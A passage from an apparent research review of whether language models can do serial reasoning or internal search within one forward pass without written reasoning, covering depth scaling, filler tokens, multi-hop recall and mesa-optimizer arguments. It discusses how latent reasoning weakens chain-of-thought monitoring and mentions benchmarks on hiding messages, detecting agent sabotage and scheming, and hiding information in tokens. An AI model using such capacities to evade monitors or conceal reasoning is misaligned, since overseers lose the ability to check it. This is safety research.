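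The formula also implies how much width is needed to replace depth. At the best shape, limited width accounts for twice as much of the loss as limited depth. Halving the number of layers doubles the loss from limited depth, so keeping the total the same requires halving the loss from limited width. That takes vectors twice as long and about twice as many parameters in total. This is close to the result of the routing experiments, where the vectors had to be 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. The required length rises quickly as more layers are removed. With 40% of the layers, the vectors have to be four times as long. With a third of the layers or fewer, no vector length is enough, because the loss from limited depth alone at least equals the original model's loss from both limits.

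The limit is stricter in the other direction, since no number of layers can make up for halving the vector length. These figures come from adding the separate terms, which Liu and Gore expect to be accurate only for large, well-trained models. They fitted the formula mostly to shapes close to the best one, so it is least reliable for extreme shapes. If it holds there, width and depth can replace each other only within a narrow range, at least for predicting text.

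### The case against more layers

*The Depth Delusion* makes the strongest claim for width. It argues that training signals fade on their way back to the early layers, so adding layers beyond a critical depth makes a model worse. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, a 32-layer model had a loss of 2.298, while a narrower 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417. By the paper's formula, GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers instead of 96.

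The evidence for this is weak. At about 1 billion parameters, the paper's own results barely depend on depth over a wide range:

| Layers | Vector length | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 2.897 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |

The paper advises developers never to use more layers than 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the vector length. For vectors of 2,432 numbers, that means at most 19 layers. But the paper's best 3-billion-parameter model had 40 layers with vectors of that length.

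The paper also concludes that the best width grows much faster with compute than the best depth, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.12. However, in the derivation, the loss depends on width and depth only through the total number of parameters, so it cannot determine how to divide the parameters between them.

The training settings may have put the deep models at a disadvantage too. Every model used the same peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, without a correction for depth, the best learning rate fell by half between 8 and 24 layers. Setting the rate too high, at 0.020, raised the loss by 0.023 nats with 8 layers and by 0.098 nats with 20. The larger increase is nearly the size of the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models. With the correction, one rate worked well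 at every depth. These experiments used a different training algorithm and made the models wider as they got deeper, so they show only that the learning rate could have caused the gap.

### Computation and training time

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Gemstones* by adjusting the learning rate to each model's size. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and vectors of 256 to 3,072 numbers, each on 350 billion tokens. For the same amount of arithmetic, deeper models had a lower loss on four collections of web text. They also scored higher on standard benchmarks. Among the models with about 1 billion parameters, accuracy rose when depth increased from 8 layers to 18, and again from 18 to 36.

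The ranking changed when McLeish and colleagues compared models by hours of processor time. Wider models then reached a given loss sooner, because many processors can share the work within a layer. They divided the work only in this way, as is common in open research. They did not try pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different processors and keeps them all busy with different batches of data. They warn that the advantage of width may not carry over to developers who use pipeline parallelism. *The Depth Delusion* suggests that the industry has built models that are too deep because pipeline parallelism is relatively simple.

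Pipeline parallelism can increase the number of tokens processed per hour, but it cannot reduce the time each token takes, because every token must still pass through all the layers in turn. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each extra layer delays every one of them. Widening the layers need not add this delay if there are enough processors to share the work.

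One recent experiment found an advantage for depth even with computation per token held constant. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study summarized by Raschka, tested mixture-of-experts models that run the middle half of their layers twice, which makes them one and a half times as deep. The researchers shortened the vectors to keep computation the same, then added experts to restore the total number of parameters. The deeper, narrower models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. This modest saving suggests that the usual designs are somewhat too shallow for the computation they use. It is far below the 50% to 90% that Kahn mentions for looped models in general.

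Near the best shape, designs differ little in loss, but wider ones run faster, so developers have a reason to choose width. The slow growth of depth therefore does not show that serial steps are useless. If *SMELT* is right, developers have been giving up a small improvement for faster models.

### Whether models use the layers they have

A deep network does not necessarily carry out a long chain of steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, using Llama 3.1 70B and school mathematics problems. They ran the model with and without a given layer and measured how much each later layer's output changed. If the later layers build on the skipped one, their output should change a great deal.

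Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly affected the layers after it, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but changed the model's prediction about as much. The layers in the second half seem to do useful work mostly independently of one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had little effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second half appears to refine the next-token prediction rather than compute intermediate results for later use.

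They then tested whether harder problems use more layers. If a model worked through a problem step by step in one pass, later steps should happen in later layers. They replaced the vector at one token and layer with an uninformative average to find out how deep into the network the model still needed the information there. On an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network, whichever step they belonged to. The larger model also did not use deeper layers for harder competition problems or for questions that require linking more facts.

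*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also trained linear maps to predict the vectors in a deep Qwen model from those in a shallower one. Each layer best matched the layer at the same relative position, such as middle to middle. If the deeper model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its last layers should have had no good match. The later conference version extends the analysis to a third family of models, OLMo 2, and reaches the same conclusions.

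These results suggest that the number of layers overstates how many dependent steps a language model normally takes. But they are less conclusive about multi-step problems than about the second half of the network. A model that joins steps in pairs, as the trained path-finding models did, needs only one more layer for four steps than for two. A one-layer difference would be hard to detect among the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. The main layer-skipping results also come from only ten problems.

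### Averaging instead of chaining

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla study and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. This is consistent with a simple inverse relationship, in which doubling the layers halves that part of the loss. It fits less well with Levine and colleagues' conclusion, which would follow if that part of the loss shrank exponentially with depth.

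To explain the relationship, they considered three ways a network might use its layers:

- Each layer builds more abstract results from those of the layer before.
- The layers follow a smooth path toward the answer in small steps, and more layers make the steps finer.
- Many layers make similar, independent estimates, and the errors partly cancel when the network adds them up.

They measured how far each layer of Pythia-410m, a small public model, turned the vector at each token. Throughout the middle layers, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar small amounts. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. If the layers built ever more abstract results, easy tokens should settle early while difficult ones kept changing. In deeper Pythia models, the average change per layer was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive changes pointed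 in almost unrelated directions, which does not look like a smooth path.

Experiments that trained small artificial networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a fixed 128-layer network supported the third explanation. When all the layers of the fixed network were identical, so that its vectors followed a smooth path, the error of fully trained imitators was inversely proportional to the cube of their depth. When its layers had independent random weights, the error was inversely proportional to depth itself, and the imitators' layers behaved like Pythia's.

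If this explanation is right, much of the depth of current language models does not provide serial steps for search, because averaging 40 estimates is not a chain of 40 steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For example, the layers might form a fixed number of groups, each with a different job, that grow as the model gets deeper. The model would then carry out a short chain of steps, with some averaging in each.

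Neither study shows that a network cannot use its layers in sequence. The small transformers that learned to climb trees and merge paths did use their layers this way, because their training problems could not be solved otherwise. Training on ordinary text may create much less pressure to learn long chains, especially if a model can write out its intermediate steps.

### What an average loss can hide

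The loss studies could miss gains from depth that matter for search, because few tokens in ordinary text require a long chain of reasoning and an improvement on those tokens barely changes the average loss. Suppose extra layers reduced the loss by 1 nat on one token in a hundred, nearly tripling the probability of the right answer there. The average would fall by only 0.01 nats, less than the difference in loss between the 24-layer and 48-layer models with 1 billion parameters in *The Depth Delusion*. The measurements on Pythia describe what happens at nearly all tokens, so they too could miss a different use of depth at a few.

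Results on narrower tasks suggest that depth matters more for reasoning than the average loss implies. According to McLeish and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best vector length for models of mathematics problems was only about 5 times the number of layers, compared with 64 times for text. McLeish and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Tay and colleagues, in which a model's shape had little effect on its loss before fine-tuning but strongly affected its performance on tasks afterward.

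Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half the layers of a language model and found little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics. Csordás and colleagues also compared 132 public models and found that deeper ones scored higher on a set of benchmarks, even after controlling for other measures of scale. This comparison cannot rule out that the developers of deeper models also used better data or training methods.

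## Tests of frontier models: problems solved without written reasoning

Language models have become only slightly deeper since GPT-4, but much better at answering hard questions without writing out their reasoning first. Researchers call this no-CoT performance. Testing it is the main way outsiders can learn what the largest closed models can do within a forward pass.

### Measuring questions in human minutes

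Evaluators often express a model's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. METR measures time horizons on software tasks and lets the models reason in writing.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) applies the time-horizon idea to models that write no reasoning. The post summarizes the researchers' paper *Think Fast*, published in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing out reasoning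 before they answered. The main results use only tasks with short answers, which leave little room for reasoning within the answer itself.

The difficulty of a question is the average time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. The team had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for estimates and gave it examples with known human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

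P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the human time, h the model's horizon and s a number that sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

Ward and colleagues found that the no-CoT horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not to work out a complex long-term plan. With written reasoning, horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 182 days. The two trends ran at a similar pace until GPT-4, then diverged because most later progress came from written reasoning.

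These figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and the interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. When the team used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time was similar, at 349 days, but the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years. The team also measured difficulty without human times, using the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days and reached about 1,500 tokens with GPT-5.5.

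Human minutes are also a poor measure of serial steps. A person does nearly everything in sequence, so the time a task takes reflects its total work more than its longest chain of dependent steps. In the short-answer set, nearly all the evidence about tasks longer than half an hour comes from one type of task, in which the model reads the record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent attempted sabotage. A person needs a long time to read such a record, but a transformer processes all the record's tokens in parallel. A long time horizon on this task could therefore come entirely from width.

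### Growth in the horizon and growth in depth

The no-CoT horizon has almost certainly grown faster than depth. At one doubling every 373 days, it grew about eightfold between GPT-4's release and April 2026, when the trend data end. Even at the slow end of the confidence interval, it would have tripled. Under Redwood Research's projection, which overstates depth growth in public models, models would have become only about 1.9 times as deep over the same period.

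The trend does not show what caused the growth. In Redwood's projection, active parameters grow sixteenfold in the time depth takes to double. The horizon grows roughly tenfold in that time, and the added parameters could explain this as well as the added depth. Developers also used more training data and better methods. The trend therefore doesn't establish that doubling the layers of a model like GPT-5.5 would by itself raise its horizon from three minutes to about half an hour.

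These causes are hard to separate statistically because depth rises so regularly with size that few models are unusually deep or shallow for their size. Researchers therefore can't use a correlation across commercial releases to predict what would happen if a developer doubled a model's depth without changing its size. To measure the effect of depth alone, they would have to train models that differ in depth but not in size, data or training methods, as in the routing and deduction experiments.

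### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be deeper than its predecessors, possibly because of looping. In September 2026, members of the *Think Fast* team tested it on 37 of their benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
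|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring the rule behind a grid pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Multi-step lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle with pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (similar to sudoku, with arithmetic) | 3% | 15% |

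The number of dependent steps does not explain this pattern, since Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without error. This shows that the model has learned to follow a chain reliably, but doing so does not require unusual depth. With pointer doubling, ten links in a prompt would need only about five layers, and even one link per layer would use a small part of a large model's depth.

In Sudoku and KenKen, each entry restricts many others, and people who get stuck usually try a number, follow its consequences and go back if it leads to a contradiction. This is search in the full sense, and Astra improved least on these puzzles. Chess puzzles and the Tower of London also involve choosing among moves, but a strong player can often recognize a good chess move from the position. The large gains on these two tasks may therefore reflect better recognition, better search or both.

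The comparison between the two models is slightly uneven. Astra received a new system prompt that told it to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking. It ran at the lowest reasoning setting tested, whereas GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off. Astra also answered each question once instead of eight times. The testers found no hidden reasoning tokens and doubt that the differences matter much. But they did not report results for GPT-5.5 with the new prompt, so part of the gain might come from the prompt.

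### Benchmarks that do not exist

Astra did so well that the testers could not fit a useful curve. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and its success no longer depended much on how long a question takes a person. The fitted value of s was only 0.276. The curve implies that Astra succeeds on 80% of one-minute questions and half of those that take two and a half hours. It also implies, implausibly, that Astra would instantly solve a fifth of the problems that take a person about 380 hours.

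To make the curve steeper, the testers added ten invented benchmarks that would take humans 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The table shows how this and another adjustment changed the estimated horizon.

| Benchmarks included | Time at which Astra succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| Real short-answer benchmarks only | 2.5 hours |
| Real benchmarks plus ten invented ones | 18.7 minutes |
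| Only real benchmarks that Astra has not saturated | 9.2 minutes |

The estimated horizon depends heavily on how many benchmarks the testers invent. If the shortest invented benchmark takes two hours, the median estimate is 1.1 hours with one benchmark, 39 minutes with three and 16 minutes with twenty. The testers believe the true horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

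Some readers objected that the zeros assume what the test should measure. One asked what evidence supported the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict them. Another would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. This reader would say only that Astra's horizon, if it has one, is probably more than eight minutes. The testers replied that a curve fitted to saturated benchmarks is uninformative too, and that a model that fails at KenKen would surely fail at some much longer puzzles.

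The objection is sound, since a suite could also include long tasks that consist mostly of reading. More importantly, a single horizon no longer describes the model. On the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an agent's record. The median is two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure, but it excludes everything Astra has mastered. Scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of progress than any combined horizon.

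### Extra positions without extra layers

Adding filler tokens is the closest thing to a controlled test of width in frontier models, because it adds positions without changing the weights or the number of layers. The filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, goes between the question and the answer. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that filler placed before the question should not help, since those positions cannot attend to the question.

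According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 performed the same with filler as without it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that many newer models do benefit. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 900 fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning, filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024.

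Greenblatt also checked whether the model was just responding to an encouraging prompt. The default prompt described the filler as extra space for the model to work on the problem. Accuracy was 51.1% with that description, 50.4% without it, and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as distractors. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. Repeating the question five times had the same effect as filler, and it worked more reliably for weaker models.

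Hundreds of extra positions lengthened the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, making it about 1.3 times as long. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, models gain that much in about five months. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the extra positions might help only with the arithmetic.

Astra gained more. The table shows the percentage-point change in its score with different amounts of filler, as reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

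| Benchmark | Score without filler | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Numerical scheming problems | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

With 500 filler numbers, Astra's errors in mathematics fell by more than half. Doubling the filler to 1,000 numbers did not reduce them further. This could be because the computation has only a limited amount of parallel work, or because the model never learned to use so many positions.

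Filler did not improve Astra's scores on causal reasoning, multi-step lookup or a test of tracking people's beliefs, but Astra already scored at least 99% on all three, so it had almost no room to improve. On the hash task, which the testers count as serial reasoning, it had plenty of room to improve but gained only four or five points. Even ten filler numbers made Astra worse on the scheming problems, so extra text can also interfere. The testers did not report filler results for sudoku, KenKen, chess or ARC-AGI, where they would be most informative about search.

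*Reading Between the Dots* examined how the public models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use filler positions in fact retrieval, calculations with several independent parts, and string manipulation. Attention carried information from the question to the filler and then to the answer. When the researchers replaced the stored attention vectors at the filler positions with those from another example, the model's answer changed to match that example. Parallel computation at these positions therefore affects the output, although these tasks do not require the model to compare plans.

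### Recalling two, three and four facts in a row

Fact-recall questions measure serial steps more cleanly. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall the age before it can recall the element. Each recall is called a hop.

Models can often answer a multi-hop question correctly without working through the intermediate steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues warn that a model may have seen the question's first and last items together in training, or may guess a common answer. They excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together. Balesni and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which the models could not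 have seen before. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that chain unrelated real facts, such as a composer's age at death and the winner of a Nobel Prize. Guessing the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the chained questions correctly with written reasoning, so its wrong answers without written reasoning came mostly from failing to combine the facts.

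| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler to 300 | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4's scores are its best across several prompt formats. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround that discarded answers with visible reasoning, and estimates a slightly below 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

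Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a steeper drop than the other scores would suggest. With filler, Gemini answers 60% of two-hop questions. If each further hop also succeeded 60% of the time, it would answer 36% of three-hop questions, which is close to the actual 34%, and 22% of four-hop questions, which is far above its actual score. So the model may run out of layers after three hops, but the four-hop questions also combine different types of facts, which may make them harder.

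The difficulty seems to lie in retrieving facts, not in following links. When Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. A likely reason is that a model stores a given fact in particular layers. If it works out the first answer only after the layers that hold the second fact, it can't go back to them. Looping might help, even if it adds few layers in total.

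A related experiment compares parallel and serial recall almost directly. Opus 4.5 gave the correct sum of two recalled numbers 85.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 89.0% of the time. The two facts do not depend on each other, so a model can retrieve them in parallel. When the models instead had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, which adds one dependent lookup, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The harder questions used a slightly different mix of facts, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

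Longer sums show that parallel recall also has limits. Models were better at adding N facts than at following a chain of N hops, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Some wrong answers were close. With six facts and filler, the median total was 288, and Gemini's answer was within 10 of the correct total three-quarters of the time.

Filler adds no serial steps, so it is surprising that it helps with chains of hops. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that the model makes many unreliable attempts in parallel and then takes something like a majority vote. If the wrong attempts give many different answers, the right answer can still be the most common even when most attempts fail. Alternatively, the extra text may make the question more prominent. No one has yet tested either idea on Greenblatt's questions. If the first idea is right, width makes each step more reliable instead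 of replacing steps, which would explain why filler raises scores on two and three hops but does not get models to four.

### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that no-CoT reasoning improves with lower perplexity after pretraining and with some changes in architecture. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

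In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT ability, and argues that developers should publish both figures. OpenAI has begun to do so, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as an industry-wide measure of progress.

The link between perplexity and no-CoT ability makes it more plausible that models can gain this ability without becoming deeper. Loss depends only weakly on a network's shape, so a developer can lower perplexity with more parameters and data while hardly changing the number of layers. But architecture also matters, so two models with equal perplexity may still differ in how many dependent steps they can take.

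The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the same ability with mathematics problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, reports that Astra solved problems without written working that take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was an estimated 6 minutes. *Think Fast*'s own mathematics benchmark gives Astra a horizon of about 24 minutes, with a confidence interval from 17 to 41, so two separate tests found a large jump.

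AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several properties that make models easy to monitor and are now weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

### Wider search, better shortcuts or better use of the layers

Learned shortcuts probably account for part of the progress. When Greenblatt tried problems from well-known mathematics competitions, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of them immediately, and its accuracy did not depend on their difficulty. This suggests that it had memorized them. He therefore gathered problems from more obscure sources, and on those its accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose. Even without memorizing answers, a model can learn that certain positions or patterns call for certain responses.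 Such patterns could help with both chess puzzles and ARC-AGI, and a larger model has more room to store them. In that case, width replaces serial steps by storing the results of earlier work, as a lookup table does.

Shortcuts do not explain the progress on unrelated facts well, because models are unlikely to have seen those facts together. Without filler, two-hop accuracy rose from 9.7% with GPT-4 to 46% with Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that newer models make better use of their layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of a language model's layers contributes little to multi-step computation, so better training could make use of those layers without adding more. However, Google does not publish Gemini's depth, so extra layers may also have helped, and they are an obvious possible explanation for Astra.

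The evidence for a wider search is weaker. Tests with filler show that frontier models can use extra parallel capacity, but the gain for Opus 4.5 was equivalent to a horizon only 1.3 times as long, whereas AISI's figures for Astra imply a horizon nearly seven times as long as that of earlier models. Scores on Sudoku and KenKen, which seem to depend most on trying alternatives, rose by only 6 and 12 points. Nobody has looked inside these models to see whether they generate and compare candidate solutions while answering such puzzles.

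A filler test on sudoku and KenKen would be an easy first step. If Astra fails because it has too little room to consider alternatives in parallel, several hundred extra positions should help. If it fails because the chain of deductions is too long, the extra positions should make individual steps more reliable but otherwise make little difference.

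## Arguments about learned optimizers: does limited depth prevent internal search?

The debate about whether neural networks search internally is older than most of this evidence. It began with an argument that training would favor search, and limited depth soon became one of the main objections.

### Why training might favor search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce mesa-optimizers, models that run a search of their own, partly because search is compact. A network that memorizes routes through mazes has to store every turn, while a general path-finding procedure takes little space and works in any maze. Training tends to favor simple solutions, so it may favor the general procedure.

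They also argued that search helps in varied environments. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Training can do P bits of optimization in total, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. If it spends f(x) bits on building a model that can do x bits of searching itself, the optimization available in each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to spread its optimization over all N situations, but the model can apply its whole search to the one it is in. Suppose training has P = 1,000 bits of optimization available and uses f(x) = 500 of them to find a search that adds x = 20 bits in each situation. With ten situations, a model without search gets 100 bits for each and a model with search gets 70. With 100 situations, the model without search gets 10 bits for each and the model with search gets 25.

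Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they expected some pressure against search. Training that penalizes running time should favor heuristics worked out in advance. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A transformer's fixed number of layers has an effect similar to a running-time penalty because it limits x.

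### A fixed budget of computation

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that the case for compactness leaves out the computation needed to run a search. Some short programs are very slow. One that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average for 20 items. Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, so a thermostat that only reacts to the temperature does not search.

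Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size computation. As an illustration, Vendrov gives the network at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If the network uses some of that arithmetic on candidates it then rejects, it has less left for better heuristics, so Vendrov expects training to produce something closer to a loose collection of heuristics than to a search algorithm.

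Extra width increases the computation available in each layer, but it doesn't determine whether training uses that computation for search or for heuristics. GPT-3 does nearly 2 billion multiply-adds per layer for each token, about 18 times Vendrov's figure, but has only about twice as many layers as his 50 steps. If evaluating one candidate takes a million multiply-adds, a GPT-3 layer could evaluate about 1,800 candidates instead of 100. It could also hold 18 times as many heuristics. The argument is therefore about what training is likely to select, and does not show that a shallow network cannot search.

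Vendrov allows for exceptions such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so training may well produce a search. A fixed-depth network that compared many candidates on an ordinary task where good heuristics were available would seriously weaken the argument. The network that plans routes in Sokoban is not such a case, because it runs its layers repeatedly and simple heuristics work poorly on the puzzle.

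johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replies that efficient search rarely consists of listing complete plans and testing them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a free hour, then pick a store near wherever they will be at that time. Solving a simplified version of the problem first rules out most plans before anyone has to consider them. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives a straight-line distance to the exit, which helps decide which passages to try.

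Vendrov found this argument strong and became substantially more inclined to expect searches guided by heuristics. When johnswentworth also argued that search is useful because it can call itself on smaller problems, Vendrov replied that this favors search only in recurrent networks. In a standard transformer, each level of subproblems that depends on the previous one needs more layers. Simplifying a problem reduces the width a search needs, but it may therefore add serial steps.

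### Solving a problem or recalling a solution

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Beren, 2022) makes a related distinction between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems how to map a problem to a solution, then applies that mapping once to each new problem. Training takes a lot of compute, but each later answer takes little.

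Direct and amortized optimizers behave differently on unfamiliar problems. Given only the rules of chess and enough computing time, a direct optimizer can play arbitrarily well. An amortized optimizer has to see millions of games, and its play in strange positions depends on how well it generalizes from them. Beren therefore thinks amortized systems are probably safer, since they are less likely to gain abilities suddenly or behave in ways far removed from their training.

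Nearly all neural networks are amortized in this sense, but the learned mapping could itself contain a direct optimizer. Beren thinks a powerful one would be hard to build in a fixed-length forward pass without recurrence, though he is fairly uncertain. He adds that an optimizer could form across several passes by hiding information in the tokens it writes. One reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that feedforward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. The summary *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2023) treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum.

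Learning from examples in a prompt shows how hard it can be to place a network on this spectrum. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, hypothesize that transformers perform well because their architecture favors a learned optimization process within the forward pass. Garg and colleagues (2022) gave a 12-layer transformer example inputs and outputs from an unfamiliar small neural network and had it predict further outputs. It did about as well as a network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent.

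Twelve layers cannot run 5,000 such steps one after another, so the transformer must use a method with fewer sequential steps. We cannot tell from its accuracy alone whether that method is an efficient optimization or a learned shortcut. Either way, the method fits a prediction to data and does not choose actions by their consequences.

A new board game would test Beren's view more directly. Suppose a model was given the rules in its prompt and, without writing out any reasoning, played about as well as a tree-search program. If the game was too unlike known games for learned patterns to help, this would be strong evidence of direct optimization within a forward pass.

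### Choosing among 1,000 actions in five layers

Search does not require a loop or a tree. For example, a transformer could consider 1,000 actions in parallel, given a prompt that describes a situation and a goal, followed by 1,000 filler tokens and a final answer token. This assumes that two layers are enough to predict what each action would do.

| Layer | Computation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attention copies the situation and goal to every filler position, and the MLP turns each position's number into a different candidate action |
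| 2 and 3 | The MLPs predict the outcome of each action |
| 4 | The MLP scores each predicted outcome against the goal |
| 5 | The answer position attends to the highest score and copies that action |

In the last layer, the attention on candidate i is proportional to e^(βsᵢ), where sᵢ is its score and β sets how sharply attention favors high scores. If the best candidate beats every other by at least Δ, it receives a share of at least

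1 / (1 + 999e^(−βΔ))

This reaches 99% when βΔ is about 11.5. With a million candidates, βΔ must be about 18.4, so selecting from a much larger set requires only a somewhat larger βΔ.

This network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it searches a set of possible actions for one that scores well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition does not require repeated steps. If ordinary training produced the network, it would be a mesa-optimizer.

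Without the requirement of an explicit objective, almost any network might qualify as an optimizer. Every language model scores its whole vocabulary before the software picks a token, and an image classifier scores every label. Yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not generally perform optimization. In the five-layer network, the goal is separate from the predictions, so researchers could replace the goal's vector and check whether the network chose the action best suited to the new goal. They could also raise a losing candidate's score above the winner's. If the output did not change, the network would not be choosing by comparing those scores, even if a probe could find many candidates.

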